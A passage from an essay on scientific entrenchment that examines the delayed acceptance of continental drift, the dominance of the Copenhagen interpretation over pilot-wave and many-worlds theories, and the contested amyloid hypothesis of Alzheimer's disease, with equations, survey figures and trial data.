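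The remaining reason was technical. There were two accounts of how the crust balances, one due to George Airy and the other to John Henry Pratt. Suppose that a mountain range rises 3 km above a plain, and that the crust has a density of 2.8 and the rock below it 3.3 (in grams per cubic centimetre). On Airy's account, the range floats on a root of extra crust, which must have a thickness of

$$r = \frac{3 \times 2.8}{3.3-2.8} \approx 17 \text{ km}$$

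In Pratt's version, mountains have no root. The crust reaches the same depth everywhere, say 100 km below the plain, and the mountains stand higher because their rock is lighter, with a density of $2.8 \times 100/103 \approx 2.72$. American surveyors had used Pratt's version to predict gravity across the United States very precisely. But colliding continents should squeeze and thicken the crust, as in Airy's version, so accepting drift meant giving up a method that worked.

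This was a reasonable objection in the 1920s. It became much weaker when the Dutch geophysicist Felix Vening Meinesz measured gravity at sea and got results that conflicted with Pratt's model. Earthquake studies had refuted the model by the mid-1930s. William Bowie, one of the surveyors who had relied on it, wrote in 1936 that Wegener's hypothesis was "something that should be looked into". Few Americans did so. The Second World War soon took many of them away from research, but opposition to drift had already continued after one of the best arguments against it failed.

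### Geography as a hedge

A hedge is a minority share of a field's effort given to a less favoured theory as insurance. Nobody planned one for drift, but geography produced something like it. *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2*, from the American science education group NCSE, notes that few North American geologists worked on the southern hemisphere, so drift answered questions they were not asking. Du Toit and the Australians faced those questions in the rocks of their own countries.

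In Zollman's simulations, sparse communication keeps rival theories in play. Geologists in different regions, by contrast, disagreed partly because they had different things to explain, and they could go on disagreeing while reading each other's work. Du Toit's expedition, for instance, had American funding, and he published the results in Washington.

The arrangement also protected the theory poorly in other ways. Geologists in the southern hemisphere kept drift alive because they relied on local evidence, and Americans could discount it for the same reason. Few people anywhere discussed the theory in the 1940s, and du Toit died in 1948. Support depended on individuals as well as places, since the strongest defender of drift in the United States, Reginald Daly, taught at Harvard. Still, the few supporters left behind detailed predictions and Holmes's mechanism, which others could take up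 when new evidence arrived.

### Whether drift deserved pursuit

Šešelja and Weber ask whether geologists in the 1920s should have thought drift worth working on, which is a lower standard than accepting it. They say that a theory clearly deserves pursuit if it meets certain criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires | Drift in the mid-1920s |
|---|---|---|
| Significant explanations | The theory explains things that matter to the field at the time | It explained shared fossils, matching rocks and ancient climates |
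| Internal unity | Its central ideas are no less unified than its main rival's, or it offers a way to unify them | One hypothesis covered many facts, while its rivals needed land bridges as well |
| Links to other fields | It fits established theories elsewhere at least as well as its rival does, or offers a way to do so | It fitted isostasy, which contradicted contraction |
| A programme | It suggests how to work on its main problems | It directed attention to the rock beneath the crust |

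A theory remains worth pursuing if it comes to explain more or develops better plans for its unsolved problems. Drift did so in the 1920s and 1930s through the work of du Toit, Holmes and Vening Meinesz. Šešelja and Weber conclude that it was rational to withhold acceptance of the theory but irrational to dismiss it as unworthy of work. Many of its supporters claimed only that it deserved pursuit. The American geologist Chester Longwell wanted drift "tested and tried fairly along with others".

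Šešelja and Weber argue that the method of multiple working hypotheses, which American geologists favored, itself encourages people to pursue several theories at once. That seems right, and it makes the Americans' dismissal of drift look inconsistent. It also answers the objection that it is unfair to judge American geologists by standards they did not share.

A bigger problem is that the programme criterion is easy to satisfy. It counts Wegener's two forces in the theory's favour because people could check them, even though they failed the check. The criteria also ignore what else a geologist could have done with the time. The case for pursuing drift was therefore modest when Wegener's book appeared and much stronger after du Toit's survey, which could have produced evidence against it. It is fair to call Willis "irrational" in 1944, but the word is too harsh for a geologist who had better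 things to work on in 1922.

A scientist who followed the growth requirement and pursued only theories with recent progress would have dropped drift just before the decisive evidence began to appear. The historian Rachel Laudan judged that drift stood still or even regressed between 1930 and 1955. Šešelja and Weber dispute this for the 1930s but agree that the theory did not grow in the 1940s.

Weber and Šešelja (2020) argued that geologists rejected Wegener's version of drift and accepted a later one because of how well each version solved its problems. The sociologist of science Pablo Pellegrini replies in *About the Reaction to Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate* (2022) that a philosopher who finds one theory better cannot infer that scientists chose it for that reason. This is a fair point about why geologists behaved as they did, but it leaves open whether drift deserved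 more work than it got.

### The magnetic evidence

Many rocks record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field when they form. The field is level at the equator and points straight down at the north magnetic pole, and in between its dip $I$ depends on the latitude $\lambda$:

$$\tan I = 2\tan\lambda$$

Lava that cools at 30 degrees north records the dip of Earth's magnetic field there, about 49 degrees. If geologists now find that lava at 60 degrees north, where the field dips by 74 degrees, either the land or the pole has moved. In the 1950s two British groups, led by P. M. S. Blackett and S. K. Runcorn, found such mismatches while studying the history of the magnetic field. Runcorn's group and others at first favored the idea that the pole had wandered. But if only the pole had moved, rocks of the same age on every continent would point to the same pole. By the late 1950s comparisons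 involving India and Australia suggested that the continents had moved separately.

The American geologist Harry Hess, who had joined gravity expeditions with Vening Meinesz in the 1930s, then revived Holmes's idea. In a paper published in 1962 he proposed that hot rock rises at ridges in the middle of the oceans, spreads outwards as new sea floor and sinks again at deep trenches, and that the continents move with the floor. Wegener's theory had needed a force that could push the continents through the ocean floor, but Hess's did not because the floor moved too.

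Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews at Cambridge, and independently the Canadian Lawrence Morley, worked out a test of sea-floor spreading. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, so a spreading sea floor should carry parallel stripes of rock with normal and reversed magnetization, in the same pattern on both sides of a ridge. If the floor on each side moves away at 4.5 cm a year, rock formed during a reversal 700,000 years ago should now lie 31.5 km from the ridge.

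Researchers at Columbia University's Lamont Geological Laboratory resisted the idea that the sea floor was spreading, and attributed the magnetic pattern to strongly magnetised rock that had risen through cracks in it. Lichtenstein thinks they and the supporters of spreading disagreed mainly about what to work on first. The Lamont group wanted first to explain its own samples from the sea floor, some of which seemed too old to lie so near a ridge. Hess suspected dating errors, and he was partly right. One sample, first dated at about 30 million years, turned out on retesting to be about 3 million years old.

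In 1966 Walter Pitman and James Heirtzler, both at Lamont, published magnetic profiles that the research ship *Eltanin* had recorded across a ridge in the South Pacific. The two halves of one profile were nearly mirror images. Heirtzler had co-written a paper defending the rival explanation the year before. In 1967 and 1968 Dan McKenzie and Robert Parker, and separately Jason Morgan, showed that they could describe the movements as those of rigid plates turning on a sphere, an idea that became the theory of plate tectonics.

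### How fast opinion moved

Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, reports a survey in which 22 percent of geologists accepted drift before 1961 and about 87 percent did by 1977. Many geologists must have changed their minds, as the New Jersey breast surgeons did, because retirements alone could hardly explain so large a change.

Jeffreys and several other prominent scientists still opposed drift at a Royal Society symposium in 1964, and in 1972 Paul Wesson published 74 objections to drift and plate tectonics. Pellegrini concludes that evidence mostly strengthens people's existing views, and that scientists came to accept drift because of a wider cultural shift towards seeing nature as changeable, as more people with this outlook took university posts. He notes that in the survey, recent converts and firm opponents knew equally little of the new literature.

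But the same survey found that the geologists who knew the new evidence best had generally accepted drift before 1970. The others may well have followed them without reading much, as most people in any field do with results outside their specialty. A slow cultural shift that began long before also doesn't explain why opinion changed so much in the years after the magnetic results. Heirtzler's change of position is especially hard to explain without those results.

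### Missing data and entrenchment

The delay in accepting drift was mostly due to missing data. Before the 1950s no one had measured any movement, and the best-known version of the theory relied on forces too weak to move continents. More enthusiasm for drift would probably not have produced the decisive evidence much sooner, because most of that evidence came from research done for other reasons. The British groups were studying the Earth's magnetic field, and the US Office of Naval Research paid for sea-floor surveys because they were useful to the military.

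Entrenchment explains why so few Americans worked on drift in the meantime. The most influential of them settled for land bridges, though nobody could find them. They could have repeated du Toit's comparison on other coasts or developed Holmes's mechanism without a magnetic survey of the oceans. This work might not have convinced the field by 1940, but it would have given geologists a better theory to test when the magnetic results came in.

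## Quantum mechanics and the theory that came first

Geologists eventually found the evidence they lacked on the sea floor. Physicists who disagree about what quantum mechanics means may never get anything similar, because their main theories predict the same results for every experiment anyone can now carry out. The standard account is the Copenhagen interpretation, and some philosophers and physicists think it won largely because it came first. Even if they are right, nobody can show that the field ended up with the worse theory.

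### The measurement problem

Physicists describe an electron by its wave function, written $\psi$. Erwin Schrödinger's equation of 1926 determines how $\psi$ changes over time, without any randomness. The wave function usually spreads over many places at once, a condition called superposition, yet a detector always finds the electron in just one place. Under the Born rule, which the physicist Max Born proposed, the chance of finding the electron near a point is proportional to $|\psi|^2$ there.

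Schrödinger's equation doesn't pick out one place where the electron will be found. If the equation also applies to the detector, the detector should end up in a superposition of having found the electron in one place and having found it in another. Schrödinger illustrated this with a cat in a box, where a random quantum event may release poison. According to his equation, the cat ends up in a superposition of alive and dead. The measurement problem is to explain why we only ever see one outcome.

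Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg developed the Copenhagen interpretation in the 1920s. On this view, an electron has no definite position before it is measured, and measurement makes its wave function collapse at random to a single outcome. The philosopher Barry Loewer, in *Copenhagen versus Bohmian Interpretations of Quantum Theory* (1998), complains that the interpretation's supporters have never specified which interactions count as measurements.

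Louis de Broglie proposed a different answer in 1927, and David Bohm rediscovered and completed it in 1952. In their pilot-wave theory, an electron always has a position, and the wave function steers it. Any wave function can be written as $\psi = R\,e^{iS/\hbar}$, where $R$ is the size of the wave, $S/\hbar$ is its phase (how far it is through its cycle of crests and troughs) and $\hbar$ is a constant of nature. An electron of mass $m$ then moves with velocity

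$$v = \frac{\nabla S}{m}$$

Under this rule, called the guiding equation, the electron moves fast where the phase changes quickly from place to place, and stands still where the phase is uniform. A steady wave with a wavelength of one nanometre, for example, carries an electron at about 730 kilometres a second. If electrons start out distributed according to the Born rule, the guiding equation keeps them that way, so the theory gives the same probabilities as the Copenhagen interpretation. Chance enters only because nobody knows exactly where each electron started. Schrödinger's cat is either alive or dead, depending on where its particles are.

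In 1957 Hugh Everett suggested that Schrödinger's equation always holds and that nothing else is needed. After a measurement, the wave function has branches that no longer affect one another, and an observer in each branch sees a different outcome. Physicists now call this the many-worlds interpretation. Its supporters have trouble explaining why anyone should expect the probabilities given by the Born rule if every outcome occurs.

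### Histories that did not happen

The philosopher of science James Cushing argued in a 1994 book that the order of events and other historical accidents can decide between two theories when the evidence cannot. In a review of the book, Loewer describes a chapter that imagines a past in which de Broglie answered the objections Wolfgang Pauli raised in 1927, and someone proved in the 1920s that any theory with the predictions of quantum mechanics must allow influences at a distance. Physicists might then have adopted pilot-wave theory, and would have had little reason to replace it with the Copenhagen interpretation.

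Nikolić (2013), in *Would Bohr be born if Bohm were born before Born?*, supplies steps by which this could have happened. Substituting $\psi = R\,e^{iS/\hbar}$ into Schrödinger's equation splits it into two equations without complex numbers. One is an equation that physicists already used for a moving particle, with an extra term, the quantum potential:

$$Q = -\frac{\hbar^2}{2m}\,\frac{\nabla^2 R}{R}$$

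The other describes a fluid with density $R^2$ that flows at velocity $\nabla S/m$. In Nikolić's story, physicists first take the fluid literally, as Erwin Madelung really did in 1926. They abandon that idea because detectors register whole electrons at single points, and they settle on particles steered by a wave. When Born later proposes that probabilities are fundamental, most physicists see no need for this and dismiss Bohr's ideas as philosophy.

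Nikolić acknowledges that none of this makes pilot-wave theory more likely to be true. The story also overstates how attached some 1920s physicists were to classical pictures. In *Whatever happened to Bohm?* (1995), a review of Cushing's book for Times Higher Education, the mathematician Euan Squires notes that the Copenhagen group thought even Schrödinger's waves too pictorial and preferred Heisenberg's more abstract mathematics.

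The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky tells a similar story in *If Many-Worlds Had Come First*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. In a world where physicists have always believed in many worlds, the young Huve Erett proposes that all but one part of the wave function vanishes when somebody makes a measurement. The eminent Biels Nohr asks what a measurement is. Erett then says the other parts vanish when a superposition gets "too large", perhaps 50 microns. A student reports that experimenters have just verified superposition at that size. Nohr complains that this collapse would be the only discontinuous law in fundamental physics, that it would violate special relativity, and that nobody can test it until Erett specifies when it happens.

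The dialogue makes a good case that physicists would demand more of collapse if it were the newer theory. It doesn't show that many worlds would beat every alternative, because pilot-wave theory has no collapse either. *Why Many-Worlds Is Not The Rationally Favored Interpretation*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, adds that Yudkowsky's argument assumes a superposition is several things existing at once, which is itself a hypothesis.

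### What happened to the alternatives

De Broglie presented his theory at the Solvay conference in Brussels in October 1927, before any interpretation of quantum mechanics had become standard. Pauli objected with the case of a particle that collides with a rotating object. After the collision, the wave function combines several states of rotation, and de Broglie could not show convincingly that the object ends up in one of them. He soon gave up the theory. Bohm later answered that the parts of the wave move apart and the particle ends up inside only one. Squires thinks de Broglie could have answered Pauli at the time if he had first required the theory to match quantum predictions for all measurements of position.

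In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published what most physicists took to be a proof that nobody could add hidden facts, such as definite positions, to quantum mechanics without changing its predictions. The proof relied on an assumption about sums. A measurement of an electron's spin along any direction gives +1 or −1, in suitable units. Call the spin along one axis $A$ and the spin along another axis, at right angles to it, $B$. The quantity $A+B$ is $\sqrt{2}$ times the spin along the diagonal, so its value is $+\sqrt{2}$ or $-\sqrt{2}$. Over many electrons, the average of $A+B$ always equals the average of $A$ plus the average of $B$. Von Neumann required the same rule to hold for hidden facts about a single electron, which would mean

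$$\pm\sqrt{2} = \pm 1 \pm 1$$

No choice of signs satisfies this. But a rule about averages need not hold for each electron, especially since measuring $A+B$ requires a different apparatus setting from measuring $A$ or $B$. The German mathematician and philosopher Grete Hermann criticised the assumption in 1935, and hardly anyone noticed.

Bohm's theory was a working counterexample to the supposed proof, but most physicists ignored it too. Heisenberg called it an "exact repetition in a different language" of the standard theory (quoted in Cairns 2021, *Contingent and Inevitable Elements of Quantum Mechanics*). Einstein, who disliked Copenhagen, found Bohm's theory "too cheap". The philosopher Norwood Hanson wrote in 1959 that Copenhagen's success left "little practical warrant" for alternatives (quoted in Freire 2016, *Contemporary Science and the History and Philosophy of Science*), but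 Bohm's theory shares the equations behind that success. Bohm's politics may also have hurt him, since Princeton had dismissed him over alleged communist sympathies, but it is hard to tell how much.

Everett did no better. Bohr did not take him seriously, and Everett left academic physics. Most physicists first heard of his idea in 1970, when Bryce DeWitt wrote about it in the magazine *Physics Today*.

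Bohm and Everett may have struggled because they arrived late, when physicists had been teaching the Copenhagen interpretation for decades. Timing explains less about de Broglie, who was there at the start. Copenhagen also benefited from a mistaken belief that its rivals were impossible. Hermann published a correction seventeen years before Bohm's papers, but, like the 1940 advice on staining stomach bacteria, it reached few people. Physicists also had a reasonable motive for ignoring the alternatives. After the Second World War the US government paid generously for work that applied quantum mechanics, and for that work pilot-wave theory gave the same predictions but required more calculation.

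### Bell's theorem and the cost of neglect

The Northern Irish physicist John Bell was one of the few who paid attention to Bohm. "In 1952 I saw the impossible done", he later wrote. In Bohm's theory a particle's motion can depend on what is happening to a distant particle at the same moment, a feature physicists call nonlocality. Bell said that this led him to ask whether any theory with the same predictions must be nonlocal, and his theorem of the mid-1960s shows that it must.

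A simple version uses pairs of entangled photons, which have a joint wave function. The photons fly apart, and each meets a polarising filter. If the filters are at the same angle, both photons pass or both are blocked. If the angles differ by $\theta$, quantum mechanics predicts that the probability of one photon passing and the other being blocked is $\sin^2\theta$.

Suppose that neither photon can be affected by the distant filter. To agree every time the angles match, both must then carry the same ready-made answer for every angle. Consider the answers for 0, 30 and 60 degrees. If the answers for 0 and 60 differ, then either those for 0 and 30 differ or those for 30 and 60 do. So the probabilities must satisfy

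$$P(0\neq 60) \le P(0\neq 30) + P(30\neq 60)$$

According to quantum mechanics, the left side is 0.75 and the right side is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so at least one assumption must be false. The argument also assumes that each measurement has a single result, so the many-worlds interpretation can avoid it by rejecting that assumption.

Experimenters tested predictions of this kind from the early 1970s, and the results agreed with quantum mechanics. According to Freire, most physicists had accepted entanglement as a real feature of nature by the 1980s, and it later became central to research on quantum information.

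Neglecting Bohm's theory probably delayed Bell's theorem. The argument uses nothing that physicists lacked in 1930, and Bell found it by pursuing Bohm's theory without fully accepting it. This is the best evidence that the neglect held physics back. But the theorem is only one discovery, and physicists could have reached it without Bohm, through the famous paper on entangled particles that Einstein and two colleagues published in 1935. Even with an earlier theorem, physicists might have had to wait for good enough sources of photon pairs to test it. Nobody knows what they would have failed to discover if more of them had spent the 1950s on Bohm's theory.

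### Relativity and the Copernican comparison

Philosophers often treated nonlocality as a decisive objection to pilot-wave theory. Loewer replies that Copenhagen's collapse is nonlocal too, because measuring one particle can instantly change the state of another far away. But pilot-wave theory makes the conflict with relativity more explicit. For two particles, the guiding equation for particle 1 is

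$$v_1 = \frac{1}{m_1}\nabla_1 S(x_1, x_2, t)$$

Particle 1's velocity depends on where particle 2 is at the same instant. According to special relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same instant, so the theory seems to need one true standard of which events are simultaneous, and no experiment can reveal it. In Nikolić's alternative history, physicists accept this and treat relativity as an approximation, which would have been easier in the 1920s, when relativity was new.

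Pilot-wave theory has also been slow to develop. Cairns notes that Paul Dirac found a relativistic equation for the electron in 1928, within a year of Pauli pointing out the need for one. A pilot-wave version began to appear only in 1987, and physicists still dispute whether it is properly relativistic. The delay may be partly due to how few people worked on the theory, as with the unadopted technology in Arthur's table. But Dirac worked alone and quickly, so a shortage of researchers probably doesn't explain all of the delay.

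Many worlds has less trouble with relativity, and its supporters sometimes compare it to Copernican astronomy, saying that insisting on one world is as parochial as putting the Earth at the centre. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*, agrees that many worlds is the straightforward reading of quantum mechanics if the theory applies to the whole universe, but he doubts that anyone has justified that assumption. Physicists have not tested superposition at everyday scales, or superpositions of noticeably different gravitational fields. He argues that one experiment in which such a superposition broke down for fundamental reasons could rule out the other worlds, whereas he can't imagine a plausible discovery that would put the Earth back at the centre. He gave quantum mechanics about even odds of holding at every scale.

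Aaronson also questions the charge of parochialism. Someone could fly above the solar system and watch the Earth circle the Sun, but it isn't clear that anyone could look at all the branches of the wave function from outside. These are good reasons to doubt that many worlds is obviously true, but they give little support to Copenhagen, which also lacks evidence that collapse occurs.

### What "worse" can mean here

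Height on the theory landscape combines accuracy, scope and ease of use. These theories are equally accurate, so any ranking depends on how people weigh their other merits.

| | Copenhagen | Pilot-wave theory | Many worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains what happens in a measurement | No | Yes | Yes |
| One outcome per measurement | Yes | Yes | No |
| The Born rule's odds | Assumed | Follow if particles start out distributed that way | Disputed |
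| Fit with special relativity | Poor, if collapse is a physical event | Poor | Better |

Loewer thinks that, relativity aside, pilot-wave theory "wins hands down" over Copenhagen because it is clear on points that Copenhagen leaves vague. He doesn't say the same about many worlds or theories that modify Schrödinger's equation so that collapse happens by itself. He also notes that the predictions of pilot-wave theory and Copenhagen are not strictly identical. If no collapse occurs, the cat and its surroundings remain in a superposition that someone could in principle detect, though nobody knows how to do it in practice.

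Cairns argues that Cushing's claim is narrower than it sounds. Cushing thought that physicists' picture of the world could have turned out differently, but did not say the same of the mathematics. Squires asks how long it would have taken physicists in the alternative history to notice that they could get their predictions without calculating any trajectories. That seems the strongest reply to the idea of lock-in, because many working physicists would probably have ended up using the equations and ignoring the picture, whichever one they had learned first.

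### An experiment on particle speeds

Cushing suggested that the time a particle spends inside a barrier might distinguish pilot-wave theory from Copenhagen. Loewer and Squires both said that no such measurement could distinguish them. In July 2025 a group at the University of Twente reported a related measurement in a *Nature* paper titled *Energy-speed relationship of quantum particles challenges Bohmian mechanics*.

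The group trapped photons so that they behaved like particles with mass, then sent them along a channel towards a step that they had too little energy to climb. Quantum particles can still briefly enter the region beyond such a step before turning back. Their wave function fades with distance there but its phase stays constant, so according to the guiding equation they should hardly move.

Past the step, a second channel ran beside the first, and photons crossed into it at a known rate $J$. The share that had crossed therefore served as a clock. Over a short distance $x$, photons with speed $v$ should divide so that the share in the second channel is

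$$p \approx \left(\frac{Jx}{v}\right)^2$$

For illustration, suppose $J$ is 0.02 per picosecond (a picosecond is a trillionth of a second). Photons moving at 2,000 kilometres a second cover 10 micrometres in 5 picoseconds, and 1 percent of them should have crossed by then. If 4 percent have crossed over the same distance, they were moving half as fast. The group inferred speeds of thousands of kilometres a second beyond the step, while a separate measurement of the phase gave a guiding velocity consistent with zero.

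Drezet, Lazarovici and Nabet (2025) published a comment whose abstract reads "No, it does not." They point out that the shares in the two channels depend only on the wave function, on which both theories agree, so pilot-wave theory predicts exactly what the group saw. They also estimate that light leaking from the apparatus gives the photons a guiding velocity of about 30 kilometres a second, far too low to close the gap. Daem, Durt and Matzkin (2025), in *Trajectories in coupled waveguides*, calculated the pilot-wave paths and also got the standard results.

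The experimenters, Klaers, Sharoglazova and Puplauskis, accept this. In *Reaffirming a Challenge to Bohmian Mechanics*, they say they dispute only the guiding equation, which does not follow from Schrödinger's equation. They describe a different rule, under which some photons move in and others move back out at the measured speed, and show that it gives the same density. Their clock agrees with the guiding equation when photons have enough energy to climb the step, so they asked critics for a reason, other than the guiding equation itself, why the clock should fail when photons lack that energy.

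Beck, Goldstein and colleagues argue in *Velocity of a Quantum Particle in a Classically Forbidden Region* (2026) that the clock works only if the time to cross between channels does not depend on the motion along them. For photons without enough energy to climb the step, the crossing time does depend on that motion, in standard quantum mechanics as well. The photons' wave function beyond the step is a mixture of two patterns that fade at different rates, so the share in the second channel rises with distance even if it does not measure elapsed time. Klaers and colleagues reply that over short distances the share grows in the same way whether or not the photons have enough energy to climb the step.

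The critics are right that the data cannot refute pilot-wave theory without also refuting standard quantum mechanics. The experimenters are also right that the guiding equation is an extra assumption and that other rules for the particles' motion fit the data equally well, which adds to the number of theories that experiment can't tell apart. The physicist Aephraim Steinberg told Physics World that a question such as how long a particle spends in a region can have several answers in quantum mechanics.

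### What physicists think

For a 2025 survey, *Nature* emailed more than 15,000 researchers and received over 1,100 replies. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, a reprint of *Nature*'s article, reports that 36 percent favoured Copenhagen and 15 percent many worlds. Another 17 percent chose views on which the wave function describes only what people know, 7 percent chose pilot-wave theory and about 4 percent chose spontaneous collapse. Because so few people replied, those who care about the question are probably overrepresented.

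Only 24 percent of respondents thought their favoured interpretation was correct. The rest considered it adequate or useful, which suggests that many physicists use Copenhagen without believing it is correct. Almost half of the experimental physicists chose Copenhagen, but only 20 percent of respondents who had done research on the foundations of quantum mechanics or in philosophy did. This fits the claim that physicists keep the interpretation they were taught until they examine it, although those who dislike Copenhagen may also be more likely to take up such research.

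There is little sign that any of the rivals is about to win over young physicists. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) broke the results down by career stage and found a range of views in every generation. Copenhagen's supporters are divided too, with 63 percent thinking the wave function is only information about the probabilities of results and 29 percent thinking it represents something real.

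## The amyloid hypothesis of Alzheimer's disease

Alzheimer's disease is the most common form of dementia. The leading theory of its cause, the amyloid hypothesis, is that it starts when a protein fragment builds up in the brain. Companies have aimed more drugs at that fragment than at any other target, and most of the drugs have failed. Experts disagree about whether the field has been stuck on a mistake or has been slowly getting a correct idea to work. Critics of the hypothesis, unlike physicists who prefer pilot waves to Copenhagen, could be proved right by experiment. Two large trials now under way will test the hypothesis under the conditions where it should work best.

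### The hypothesis and its genetic evidence

In 1906 the German doctor Alois Alzheimer examined the brain of a woman who had died with dementia in her fifties. He found sticky plaques between the neurons and tangles inside them. In 1984 biochemists identified the main component of the plaques as amyloid-beta, a fragment that enzymes cut from a longer protein called APP. The tangles consist of a different protein, tau. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed the amyloid cascade hypothesis. As *Amyloid β-based therapy for Alzheimer's disease* summarises it, amyloid-beta deposits come first and lead to tau tangles, then to the loss of neurons and finally to dementia.

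The best evidence for the amyloid hypothesis is genetic. People with Down syndrome have three copies of chromosome 21, which carries the APP gene, and many have the brain changes of Alzheimer's by the age of 40. Some families with an extra copy of the APP gene alone also develop the disease. Other families have mutations in APP or in two presenilin genes, one of which makes part of the enzyme that cuts amyloid-beta loose. *Autosomal Dominant Alzheimer Disease* explains that these mutations raise either the total amount of amyloid-beta or the share of its stickier form, and that another APP mutation lowers both the amount and the risk of the disease. This pattern would be hard to explain if amyloid were only a by-product of the disease.

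Inherited forms make up only about 1 percent of Alzheimer's cases, according to *The Amyloid-β Pathway in Alzheimer's Disease*. APM Reports (2019) describes how a few neurologists and leaders of the new National Institute on Aging argued in the 1970s that mental decline in old age was the same disease as the rare middle-aged condition Alzheimer had described. Researchers could then use genes found in middle-aged patients to guide the search for drugs for older ones. This had some basis, since the gene APOE, the strongest genetic risk factor for the common late form, also affects how amyloid gathers and clears. Yet many old people die with amyloid plaques but no dementia. Hardy and Higgins themselves acknowledged in 1992 that amyloid might be a response to injury, as Guth (2026) points out in *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine*.

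### The failed trials

Researchers engineered mice that made human amyloid-beta, and the animals' memories improved when drugs removed the amyloid-beta. In people, companies tried blocking BACE, an enzyme that helps make amyloid-beta, and using vaccines and antibodies that attack amyloid-beta directly. Guth collected 567 mid-stage and late-stage Alzheimer's trials that ended between 2010 and May 2026, and sorted 497 of them by the drug's intended target.

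| Target | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Amyloid | 153 | 31% |
| Neurotransmitters (to relieve symptoms) | 93 | 19% |
| Protection of neurons and their connections | 41 | 8% |
| Metabolism | 26 | 5% |
| Tau | 23 | 5% |
| Inflammation | 22 | 4% |
| Blood vessels | 20 | 4% |
| Other or unclear | 119 | 24% |

Critics often give a much higher figure for amyloid. Raymond Tesi, who founded a company to treat inflammation in the brain, estimated that 90 percent of spending on Alzheimer's research and drug development in 2015 was based on the assumption that removing amyloid was the way to succeed. That is a competitor's guess, but it could be closer than 31 percent to amyloid's true share of spending, because Guth counted a trial of 50 people the same as a trial of 2,000. *The Clinical Trials Landscape for Alzheimer's Disease* found that amyloid was still the largest class of drug, but that the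 share of trials aimed at tau was rising.

Guth lists the 12 largest Alzheimer's trials that ended early. Eleven targeted amyloid, and 10 of the 12 stopped because the drug was not working. The list therefore leaves out the successful trial of donanemab, an amyloid antibody, which would rank sixth by size. It shows that amyloid drugs accounted for most of the expensive failures, but not how often large amyloid trials fail.

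Guth also argues that sponsors ignored alternatives, since journals had published at least one rival explanation before each of the twelve trials began. This is a weak test, because one of the rivals was a 2010 laboratory finding that amyloid-beta kills microbes, which was interesting but did not justify a trial with 2,000 patients. The complaint about BACE drugs is stronger. In 2014 the biologist Robert Vassar warned in print that neurons need the enzyme for other functions. Companies still launched two more large BACE trials in 2016, and in one, patients on the drug had more side effects than those on placebo.

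After each failure, supporters of the hypothesis changed one part of it. They proposed that the toxic agent was small soluble clumps of amyloid rather than plaques, or that the drug had been given too late in the disease. A field stuck at a local maximum would make changes like these, but so would a field that had the right theory and was still learning how to use it.

### The charge of entrenchment

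Several scientists said publicly in 2019 that amyloid researchers had kept rival ideas from being funded or published. Rachael Neve, who helped to find the APP gene's link to the disease, said that an official at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) told her to work with amyloid researchers if she wanted more grants. Ruth Itzhaki of the University of Manchester found a herpes virus in the brains of people with Alzheimer's in 1991, but several journals rejected her paper before one accepted it. In 2004 she applied to the Alzheimer's Association, an American charity, for a fellowship meant for unconventional work. One reviewer gave her proposal top marks, but two dismissed it, one of them calling the subject a fringe topic.

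A former reviewer for the same charity describes its review process on the Good Science Project's website. The charity asked its two reviewers to agree on a score. This reviewer would give an original proposal that did not involve amyloid a 9, and a colleague who favoured amyloid would give it a 1. The reviewer recalls that such colleagues were angry with the applicants and determined to stop them getting funding.

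These accounts describe almost exactly the bias that Akerlof and Michaillat modelled, where evaluators mark down work by supporters of a rival theory. They are more credible because they come from proponents of different alternatives to amyloid and concern different funders. But they are recollections, mostly by people who were turned down, and none shows how amyloid proposals of similar quality fared. Itzhaki's reviewers objected that nobody had conclusive evidence for a viral cause, and a fair reviewer might have said the same.

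Dennis Selkoe of Harvard, one of the hypothesis's best-known defenders, argued in a 2025 rebuttal that researchers converged on amyloid because the evidence was strong. But in 2019 he said he had no doubt that the field would be further along if research had been broader, and he blamed small budgets. NIH spending on Alzheimer's rose from $425 million in 2012 to $2.4 billion in 2019. Paul Aisen, another leading amyloid researcher, rejected the idea that more openness would have helped. Selkoe's concession went against his own side, so it is better evidence that rival theories were studied too little than the critics' complaints are.

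Guth adds two causes that would operate even if every reviewer were fair. First, an executive who cancels a drug takes the blame at once, while one who runs a large trial that fails can blame the biology. Second, companies working on amyloid have known what they must show since the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted plaque clearance as a sign of likely benefit. The second cause can't explain the twelve large trials, though, because all of them had started by 2020 and the FDA first approved an amyloid antibody on that basis in 2021.

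### The retracted paper

In 2006 Sylvain Lesné and colleagues at the University of Minnesota reported in *Nature* that a particular soluble clump of amyloid-beta impaired memory in rats. Other researchers cited the paper thousands of times. The journalist Charles Piller recounts in *How Decades Of Research Misconduct Stalled An Alzheimer's Cure* that he received a tip about possible misconduct in Alzheimer's research in December 2021. He wrote an investigation of the paper the next year. *Nature* retracted the paper in 2024 because its images showed signs of manipulation.

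The headline on Piller's excerpt overstates how much depended on this work. The hypothesis was fourteen years old when the paper appeared, and the genetic evidence was even older. None of the drugs in Guth's list of large trials, and neither of the antibodies now on sale, was meant to remove that clump. The paper helped shift attention from plaques to soluble clumps, and some laboratories must have wasted years trying to build on it. But companies would probably have run much the same trials without the paper.

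### Lecanemab and donanemab

Two antibodies eventually slowed the disease. Their two trials randomly assigned people with early Alzheimer's to the drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting which. The main clinical scale, the Clinical Dementia Rating Sum of Boxes, scores six abilities, such as memory and personal care, from 0 to 3 each, for a total between 0 (no impairment) and 18 (the worst score).

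| | Lecanemab | Donanemab |
|---|---|---|
| People in the trial | 1,795 | 1,736 |
| Infusions | Every two weeks | Every four weeks |
| Points lost in 18 months on placebo | 1.66 | 2.42 |
| Points lost in 18 months on the drug | 1.21 | 1.72 |
| Difference | 0.45 (27% less) | 0.70 (29% less) |
| Brain swelling on scans, drug and placebo | 12.6% and 1.7% | 24.0% and 2.1% |

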